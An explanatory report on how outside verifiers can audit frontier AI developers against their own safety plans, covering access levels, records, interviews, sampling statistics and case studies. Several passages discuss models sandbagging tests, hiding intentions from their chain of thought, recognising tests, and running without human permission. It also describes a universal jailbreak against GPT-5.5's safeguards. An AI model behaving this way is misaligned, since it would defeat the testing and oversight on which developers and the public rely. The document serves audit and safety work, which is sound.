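# What access and evidence a verifier needs to audit a frontier AI developer against its own safety plan

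## What an audit against a developer's own plan has to establish

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them have published a plan for how they will assess their models for catastrophic risk and limit that risk. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and state laws in the United States call such a plan a "frontier AI framework". The company writes the plan, carries it out and, unless someone else checks, is the only judge of whether it has done so. A verifier is an outside person or body that checks whether the developer has kept to its plan.

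### What plans contain and why outsiders check them

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety plans in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Sixteen companies each agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve plans that companies had published by December 2025.

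Nine of the twelve plans set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. These plans commit the company to strengthening its safeguards before going further if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI set a similar one at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Eleven plans cover the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without the developer's safeguards. Only seven contain a commitment on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test. Two companies, Magic and xAI, set thresholds without making this commitment.

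Three American states have made the voluntary practice mandatory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write, publish and follow a safety plan. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duty from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments aligned the act with California's law. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require this. California and New York came close to requiring audits too. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee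 amended a draft of SB 53 to require them from 2030, but the enacted law does not, and New York's legislature passed an audit clause that was later removed in negotiations, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) recounts.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out a plan know far more about it than anyone else, including the company's own directors and most of its staff. This is the first reason to bring in outsiders. Rival developers also have a stake. Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so one company's false claim of safety can loosen another's limits.

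Companies also have a conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date. They argue that publishing more would be only a partial remedy, because many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. It is less clear who that expert should be. In the comparison by Homewood and colleagues, the big accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, while specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier AI but know little about compliance reviews.

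### Compliance, accuracy and adequacy

Plan compliance means that the developer did what it committed to do. Accuracy means that its claims about the outcome are true, such as a claim that a new model is below a danger threshold. Adequacy means that following the plan perfectly would keep the risk low enough.

Homewood and colleagues separate compliance from adequacy and write only about compliance. Illinois legislators made much the same choice, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends it. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had called audits premature, since there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The center replies that the audit is "relatively modest" because it checks a company against its own plan and does not evaluate the model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards.

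That answers the complaint about missing standards, because the developer supplies the standard. It is less convincing on methods, because compliance is hard to separate from accuracy. Suppose a plan requires stronger safeguards for any model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Staff run the prescribed tests on schedule, the model scores below the threshold, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. But the model had learned in training to refuse dangerous questions. It refused half of the test, and the graders counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The score therefore depended on the model's refusals as well as its ability, and a user who gets around the refusals gets all of the ability. Staff followed every testing step, but the company still released a model above its own threshold without the safeguards it promised. A verifier who reads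 only the schedule and the score will miss this breach. Finding it requires reading the test transcripts or testing the model again.

In the seven plans with a commitment on elicitation, compliance depends partly on the quality of the tests, because the developer has committed to testing in a way that does not underestimate its model's capabilities.

California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about compliance with their plans. The engrossed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same ban, in the section that the yearly audit covers. Both texts excuse a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, so a verifier may well find a claim false where a court would find no violation. The verifier needs evidence of what the model can do to judge whether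 the claim is false, whereas the court's finding depends on what the company knew.

Auditors' standard method for checking a broad promise is to break it into controls, small practices that either exist or do not. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. The objective is divided into five yes-or-no items, such as two designated monitors, a system for sorting user feedback and a quarterly review of threats. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and reports what is missing. Finance has used this method for decades, and it would make many vague plans auditable. But it checks whether a company carries out the listed activities, not whether the safety case is accurate, so a company could have all five controls in place and still have a safety case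 that was wrong.

Some commitments are hard to check even this way. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so it could comply without ever consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues propose that developers replace such sentences with stated conditions that trigger a consultation, and that reviewers flag any commitments they find too vague to check.

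Such looseness points to the main weakness of auditing a company against its own plan, which is that a demanding plan is easier to break than an undemanding one. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", and conclude that auditors should also apply outside standards, including informal best practice. State law makes empty plans somewhat harder to write. SB 53 lists ten topics that a plan must address, including thresholds, protection of weights, incident response and internal use of the company's own models, but it requires only that the developer describe how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail", which is a stricter rule for the description but still sets no minimum for the safeguards. Readers can therefore learn little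 from a clean audit about how two companies compare unless they also have both plans.

A verifier needs the unredacted version of the plan that was in force on the date of each decision. The published version may differ, because SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details and gives it 30 days to publish a material change. A company can therefore follow new rules for up to a month before the public sees them.

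### Kinds of access

What a verifier can find out depends on what the developer lets it see and do.

| Access | What the verifier can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the model and see its outputs, nothing more | Ask for the recipe for a nerve agent in fifty different phrasings and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as the probabilities of output words | See that the model refused, but that the opening word of a helpful answer was almost as probable |
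| White-box | Work with the weights and the internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), directly or through a controlled interface | Look in the activations for signs that the model knows an answer it has just got wrong |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further and test the altered version | Train away the refusals, then repeat the weapons test |
| Outside-the-box | Obtain information about the model and the company: training details, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Read the log of a pre-release test and ask the engineer who ran it which version of the model it used |
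| On-site review | Inspect the developer's premises and systems, under its security rules | Sit at a company terminal and list every account that can copy the weights |

Sources define these terms slightly differently. Brundage and colleagues, for example, list output probabilities alongside black-box access in their lightest grade of audit. The rows are also not cumulative. A verifier with full white-box access but no documents could study a model for months without learning whether the company tested it in March. Researchers have argued that black-box access alone is too little for a serious audit, but how far that is true depends on which commitment the verifier is checking.

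Verifiers also differ in how sure they claim to be. Auditors in other industries offer either limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance means that the auditor found nothing wrong after a modest amount of checking. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to state positively that a claim holds, though not with certainty. Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to AI in four AI Assurance Levels.

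### A plan with five commitments

Take an invented developer whose plan contains these commitments:

- **A.** Staff run a listed set of tests on every model before release.
- **B.** The model stays below a stated threshold of help with biological weapons.
- **C.** Safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of a defined set of harmful requests.
- **D.** The company protects the weights against a named class of attacker.
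- **E.** A named officer reviews the risk before staff put a new model to internal use.

These commitments are typical of real plans, though most plans word them less clearly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, requires light tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and again before new teams get access to a model. It also sets a goal of preventing theft of the weights "by most malicious attackers".

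Commitment A, the listed tests, concerns events inside the company. A verifier cannot tell from the model's answers whether an evaluation took place, so the evidence has to come from logs, result files and the people who ran the tests. The usual mistake is to accept a log of a test without checking which system was tested. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, and companies change these constantly, a problem Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The verifier therefore has to connect a dated test run to the version and settings that customers received.

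The biological threshold in commitment B is a claim that the model lacks an ability, and no record can establish that by itself. A test shows only that the model can do at least as well as it just did. If it does badly, it may lack the ability, or the cause may be clumsy prompting, trained refusals or sandbagging, which is a model performing below its ability in a test. The verifier has to rule out these other causes, and altered versions of the model and access to its internals can help.

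B also depends on how the developer worded the threshold. The METR template defines one level of danger in cyberattacks as the ability to solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A verifier can at least start to measure that. To assess "meaningful assistance" to a novice, a verifier needs a comparison with novices who lack the model and prior agreement on how large a difference is meaningful.

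Commitment C sets a maximum failure rate, so a verifier can test it by sampling. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability that the safeguards would hold on all *n* requests drawn at random from the defined set would be 0.99 to the power *n*. That probability falls below 5% at 299 requests, so 299 requests without a failure support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If the safeguards fail once, the verifier needs 473 requests to support the same conclusion. Black-box access is enough, provided that the verifier has the set and queries the system that customers use. The result applies only to that set, and attackers do not draw their requests from it at random. Whether a failure rate just under 1% is tolerable for questions about pathogens is a question about the plan's adequacy.

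Commitment D's claim about the weights concerns what would happen if a certain kind of attacker tried to steal them. The model's outputs can't establish this, and a history without known thefts is weak evidence because a competent thief may leave no sign. The verifier has to examine who can copy the weights and how the company would notice, and preferably have skilled people attempt a break-in. Examining the product alone can mislead, because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, a company may guard its public interface well and leave its training systems or internal code exposed. They note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

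Commitment E, the officer's review, should produce a signed and dated memo, but the memo proves only that the officer signed it. To show that the review came before staff began using the model, the verifier also needs the date of first use from system logs. It must also know that the model exists, which is hard to learn if the company has never released it. The verifier needs interviews to find out whether the officer weighed the risk before signing, and Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to hold back for fear of retaliation or of breaching confidentiality agreements. California's law offers one cross-check. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A verifier who obtains these summaries can compare their dates and contents with the officer's memo.

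## Documents, records and interviews

For some commitments, a developer's own files are most of the evidence there is. The officer's review in commitment E, for example, leaves no trace in the model. A verifier who works from files does much the same thing for every commitment. It rewrites the promise as an event that either happened or did not, and looks for the record that the event should have left. It then checks that the record existed at the time and asks someone who was there whether it is right. For the invented developer, the list might look like this:

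| Commitment | Record to ask for | How to date it | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Listed tests before release | Result files for each test, with the model version | Compare their time stamps with the release log | The engineer who ran the tests |
| B. Model below the biological threshold | Test report, and the memo ruling that the model is below | Edit history of the memo | Staff who disagreed with the ruling |
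| C. Safeguards fail on under 1% of requests | The set of requests and the count of failures | Check that staff fixed the set before they tested on it | The team that built the safeguards |
| D. Weights protected | List of accounts that can copy them; reports of trial break-ins | The outside testers' own copy of their report | The outside testers |
| E. Officer's review before internal use | Signed memo and minutes | The email that carried the memo, against the date of first use | The officer, and the first staff to use the model |

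For B and D, the records show what the company concluded and on what grounds, but not whether it was right.

Homewood and colleagues sort sources of evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company means to run itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails and request tickets, let a reviewer follow a decision through the company. Operational sources come from watching and questioning people at work, including walkthroughs in which the reviewer follows a task from start to finish. Technical sources include system logs and raw test results. The cheapest review they outline uses only structural sources, and they warn that it may miss gaps between the plan and daily practice.

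Dating a record can be harder than finding it, because a memo backdated from June to March looks the same as one written in March. The verifier can place more trust in a record that its author could not easily change, such as an email on the recipient's server or an entry in a code repository that logs every edit. A copy held outside the company is better still. If the developer claims that an outside laboratory tested its model in March, the verifier can check with the laboratory.

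A yes-or-no check is too crude for some commitments. If a plan promises to forecast when models will reach dangerous thresholds, one hasty forecast would pass. Homewood and colleagues describe an alternative from software development, a maturity scale with five levels. At the lowest level, the company does little or no forecasting. At the third, which is often the target, it has written the process down, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. The reviewer decides which level the evidence supports. This takes more judgement than a yes-or-no check and costs the company more to set up.

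### What published documents can settle

Outsiders have almost none of these records, but they can check whether a developer has published what it promised to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which committed in its plan to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

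Outsiders can also compare versions of a plan. In the second version of its plan, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In the third, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The second version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while the third referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found similar softening at xAI, where "would" became "may" in several commitments. They found no clear justification from either company, but add that a company may simplify its public text while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

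Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published plans on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a developer "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A plan that matched the best score any plan received on each criterion would reach 54%. Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

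The plans scored poorly on internal audit, where seven companies got 0% and the best, Microsoft, got 50%. They did better on external audit, where G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for committing to a yearly audit of whether it follows its plan. Anthropic scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 50% because it promises outside checks of its security and safeguards but not of its adherence to the plan as a whole. G42's score calls for some caution because the researchers worked at SaferAI, which, as they disclose, had helped G42 write its plan. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

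These scores measure what a company has put in writing. A company could score well and ignore its plan, or score badly and be careful in practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without an independent audit. Google DeepMind's sentence on safety cases has the same flaw as Anthropic's clause on expert input, so even an auditor could only look for a record that somebody considered whether an update was necessary.

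The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It gathered public material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. For their safety plans, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index finds that the leading companies' plans are fuller than before but sometimes lack measurable thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

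The survey covers matters that companies do not usually publish, such as the details of their whistleblowing policies, but the answers are self-reported. The panel members also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps each member's grades confidential, so the index summarizes informed opinion and does not show whether any company has followed its plan.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

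In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan and thereby violating California's SB 53. The case shows how far public documents can support such an accusation. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its plan, though it wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold. For models with High cybersecurity risk, the plan requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

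OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan. The company said the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model lacked that ability, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the wording of the plan was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

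Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

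OpenAI's weak point is timing, because it explained its reading of the clause in the safety report released with the model. The company may have always read the clause this way, or it may equally have noticed the problem shortly before launch. Internal records could show which is true. A verifier would ask for early drafts of the clause, any guidance to staff on how to apply it, and the advisory group's minutes from before the release. It would also want the results of the indirect tests and the score that would have counted as autonomy. If the minutes showed the group applying the narrower reading weeks before the release, they would refute the charge that it was an after-the-fact excuse. Whether a company can rely on a private reading of a public commitment would remain a legal question, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

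### Reviews of procedure

Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its plan, and in October 2024 it used the log to report on its own compliance during the plan's first year. It found four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the plan named for testing autonomy, and one reading of the plan required it to amend the plan first.
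- Some tests lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer.
- In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the plan called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than minimal risk. A reviewer with no technical knowledge could have found the late tests by checking dates. The weak elicitation matters more, and a reviewer who only confirmed that each test took place would have missed it. Anthropic's staff had described the weakness in their internal test report, so a reviewer with technical knowledge could have found it by reading the report, without using the model.

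The company responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing produces worse tests. That may well be right, but a later audit could then record full compliance even though the company tests half as often. Readers of the audit therefore also need the log of changes.

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic committed to having a third party review its compliance about once a year. It limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues marked down this restriction because it leaves out whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's log, last updated on 26 May 2026, contains no findings from such a review.

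Since February 2026 Anthropic has built its plan around risk reports, in which it makes its case for how large the risk from its models is. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent party must review a report if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Anthropic therefore makes the judgement that triggers outside review of its own report. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer. By August the trust had not requested one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

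### Reviews of risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments with access to non-public material. It checks whether the evidence supports the company's claim that a risk is low. It does not go through a plan commitment by commitment, so its reviews assess the accuracy of the company's claims more than its compliance with the plan.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team and sample data from its tests for unwanted behaviour. It also provided the evidence behind its earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of the autonomy thresholds in its safety plan. A compliance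 reviewer would want that evidence too.

Anthropic withheld some details from the public, including how it filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR saw the redacted text and judged the redactions reasonable. It named only two redactions that mattered to its conclusions: an estimate of how much more effective compute went into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not verify the compute estimate directly.

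METR agreed that the risk was low, but it listed three significant and nine minor problems with the argument. An earlier version of the review had listed six and seventeen, and the numbers fell partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. The main disagreement was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have revealed them there. METR thought a model could learn to act on such motives without writing them down, though it considered this unlikely for Opus 4.

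METR reviewed the February and March 2026 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR again worked from an unredacted copy. It found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

The next review was less favourable. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR had again drawn on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions during the earlier review. The finding shows that a reviewer can use documents and a developer's answers to reject the developer's reasoning, and can publish that rejection, though it does not mean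 that the risk was high.

### Written assurances and interviews

No record proves that a company never trained a model to hide a skill, or that nobody on its staff knows a reason to distrust a test. METR asks the developer for written assurances about such facts. It lists the assumptions its analysis depends on, and the developer states whether it can confirm each one and why.

METR first tried this with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5 in 2025. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. The public cannot judge how much confidence those answers deserve, because METR removed details of the checklist before publication, as Sato explained on METR's behalf in an online discussion.

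In its 2025 sabotage review, METR published the ten assumptions it had put to Anthropic, but not Anthropic's answers. One assumption was that no training had quietly reduced an ability that the plan's thresholds measure. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that monitoring would have caught any such behavior. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

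One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be unreliable. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the chain of thought. If a company penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, so its chain of thought reveals less. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

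The people who filled in the form seem not to have known about the problem, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had lied. A signature would not have changed what they knew. The problem came to light because a follow-up question sent somebody back to the underlying records. An assurance is therefore most useful for showing a verifier what to investigate. It also commits the company to a definite statement, which makes a later contradiction easier to spot.

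METR then tried to check the answers against what employees believed. It asked to interview people who had not seen their employer's responses, so that they could not repeat them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR arrange private conversations with them and with other employees. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose answers were broadly consistent with the company's. The design is good, but one interview is very little evidence, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

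Homewood and colleagues suggest ways to get franker answers, including anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear statement from management of what staff may disclose. They also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. An interviewer can ask whether anyone argued against a release, which documents rarely record.

### What a reviewer may publish

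A reviewer with full access may still not be free to report what it finds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement for the 2025 sabotage review, and Anthropic checked the text before publication. METR states that Anthropic changed nothing and that both sides understood the check to be for confidential information only. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied updated answers to some of METR's written questions, so it had a veto over what METR could publish about OpenAI's own assurances.

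METR got better terms for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing.

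METR disclosed that these terms sometimes led it to leave out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on the companies for access. Accounting firms similarly depend on their clients for fees, and Homewood and colleagues warn that the wish to keep a large client may make their reviews too generous. A critical finding from such a reviewer is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of one.

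### Missing, false and misleading records

Genuine records can still mislead if they are incomplete. Anthropic uses filters to block its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, it disclosed that these filters had not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and talk to its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

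A verifier who sampled the filter logs during those months would have found nothing wrong, because the logs did not include the unfiltered traffic. Anthropic later screened the contractors' messages with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company nevertheless raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low, and wrote that similar problems it did not know about were now more likely.

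To find a gap like this, the verifier has to start from a list that the safeguards team did not produce. It could use billing records or server logs to list every route by which a person can reach the model, then ask for proof that the filter ran on each. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts the same way, starting from suppliers' invoices instead of the company's ledger.

A large set of records may still be incomplete. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models, it said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully said which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, or whether it could confirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones.

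Random sampling is likely to catch habitual breaches but will probably miss an isolated one. If staff skip the sign-off for 5% of changes to a model, a random sample of 59 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one without it. If only one sign-off in a thousand is missing, that chance falls to about 6%. Major releases are few enough that a verifier can check them all and sample only routine events.

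AI models may make it practical to read far more of the record. For its August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to find anything the draft misrepresented or left out. The model produced a critique in 24 minutes. The critique, which Anthropic published, included the judgement that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". An outside verifier could use the same method, but relying on the developer's own model to check the developer would be unwise.

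Penalties help deter deliberate falsification. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That may not be much to a frontier developer, but forging a record usually takes several people, and any of them might disclose it. It also helps if many employees can see what the company tells reviewers. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic made the redacted passages available to its technical employees in general.

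Employees will speak up only if they have a safe way to do so. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its plan and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and G42 90% for their protections, while most companies scored 10% or less. A company's practice matters as well as its written policy. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

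METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle over the 2025 sabotage report, and the company answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. How strongly the lack of reports suggests compliance depends on whether staff trust the reporting channel. A complaint is useful mainly because the verifier can use it to decide which records to examine.

None of these methods helps when a commitment is too vague to break. A developer can fix this by writing down what the commitment means before anyone tests the model. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, after readers pointed out that its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one could refer either to the progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI. If OpenAI had clarified its cybersecurity clause in the same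 way, it and The Midas Project would have had much less to argue about.

Records also cannot fix an unsound test. In the 2025 review, METR doubted Anthropic's tests for unwanted behaviour because the model might have recognised that it was being tested without mentioning this in its written reasoning. That doubt would remain even if Anthropic's records of the tests were complete, honest and correctly dated. A verifier can find such a weakness by reading how the staff ran the test, but it has to test the model to learn what the model would have done under a better test.

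## Querying the model from outside

In a black-box test, the verifier can grade only the model's outputs. The inputs may be a fixed list of questions, a long task such as breaking into a simulated computer network, or a conversation in which a person or another AI model tries to talk the tested model out of a refusal. A program can grade answers that are plainly right or wrong, but an expert or a second model has to judge the rest. This is the easiest kind of access to grant because the developer has to provide little more than an account.

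### Successes and failures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it in April 2026. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which proves that it can do it. If all ten attempts had failed, the model might still have been capable of the attack, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

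Results also depend on how many attempts the model gets and how long each can run. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks with one attempt at each and 90.5% with five. The institute also capped each attempt at 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for these tasks and 100 million for the simulated networks. Scores were still rising at the caps. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

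Black-box testing can therefore refute commitment B, the promise that a model is below a biological threshold, but cannot confirm it. A model's success on a test still needs checking, because the model may have seen the answer in training or the grader may have made a mistake. Success also proves only the ability the test measured. The simulated corporate network had no active defenders, so completing the attack did not put GPT-5.5 over OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, which concerns well-defended systems.

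### How many queries commitment C needs

To support commitment C, the 1% limit on safeguard failures, a verifier needs 299 random requests without a failure. The same calculation works for any limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean queries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

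The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A verifier therefore needs about 3,000 queries without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is under one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim that it is under one in 10,000. A verifier can send 30,000 queries automatically, but grading the answers is expensive if experts have to read them.

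A developer whose safeguards fail on exactly 1% of requests would pass the 299-query test about one time in 20. But the test can also fail developers who comply. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate it promised, would have at least one failure, and so fail the test, 78% of the time. A larger sample that allows some failures is fairer. If the verifier sends 2,000 queries and allows up to 12 failures, a developer at 1% still has less than a 5% chance of passing, but one at 0.5% passes about 79% of the time.

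The verifier has to fix the sample size and the number of failures it allows in advance. Suppose it plans 299 queries, sees one failure and then extends the sample to 473, the size needed for a test that allows one failure. Allowing this second chance raises the probability of passing a developer whose failure rate is exactly 1% from about 5% to 7.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. A grader that misses half of them doubles the number of clean queries needed, to 598. The queries must also be independent, because 299 rewordings of the same question about one pathogen provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one query than to that of 299 independent ones.

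### Attackers who choose their inputs

The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success. If the safeguards fail on 1% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works whatever the request. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied. A verifier who sent the same queries in plain wording might have seen no failures. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate would then have been correct for plainly worded queries, but it would not have applied to queries that used the jailbreak, because a random sample of ordinary requests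 has almost no chance of containing a jailbreak.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a measure that suits this problem better. An automated attacker gets *n* attempts and can adjust its approach over several turns of conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI chose attackers it had not used in training, so that the model could not pass merely by having learned to resist them. The test covers the model alone, without the public product's filters.

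When a verifier runs an attack like this, it can report who tried, for how long and with what tools. If a skilled team fails to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours, a less skilled attacker will probably find it hard too. But the verifier cannot turn that result into a failure rate, and a new technique could make it obsolete the next day. A developer worried about determined attackers would do better to promise resistance to a stated amount of expert effort than to promise a percentage.

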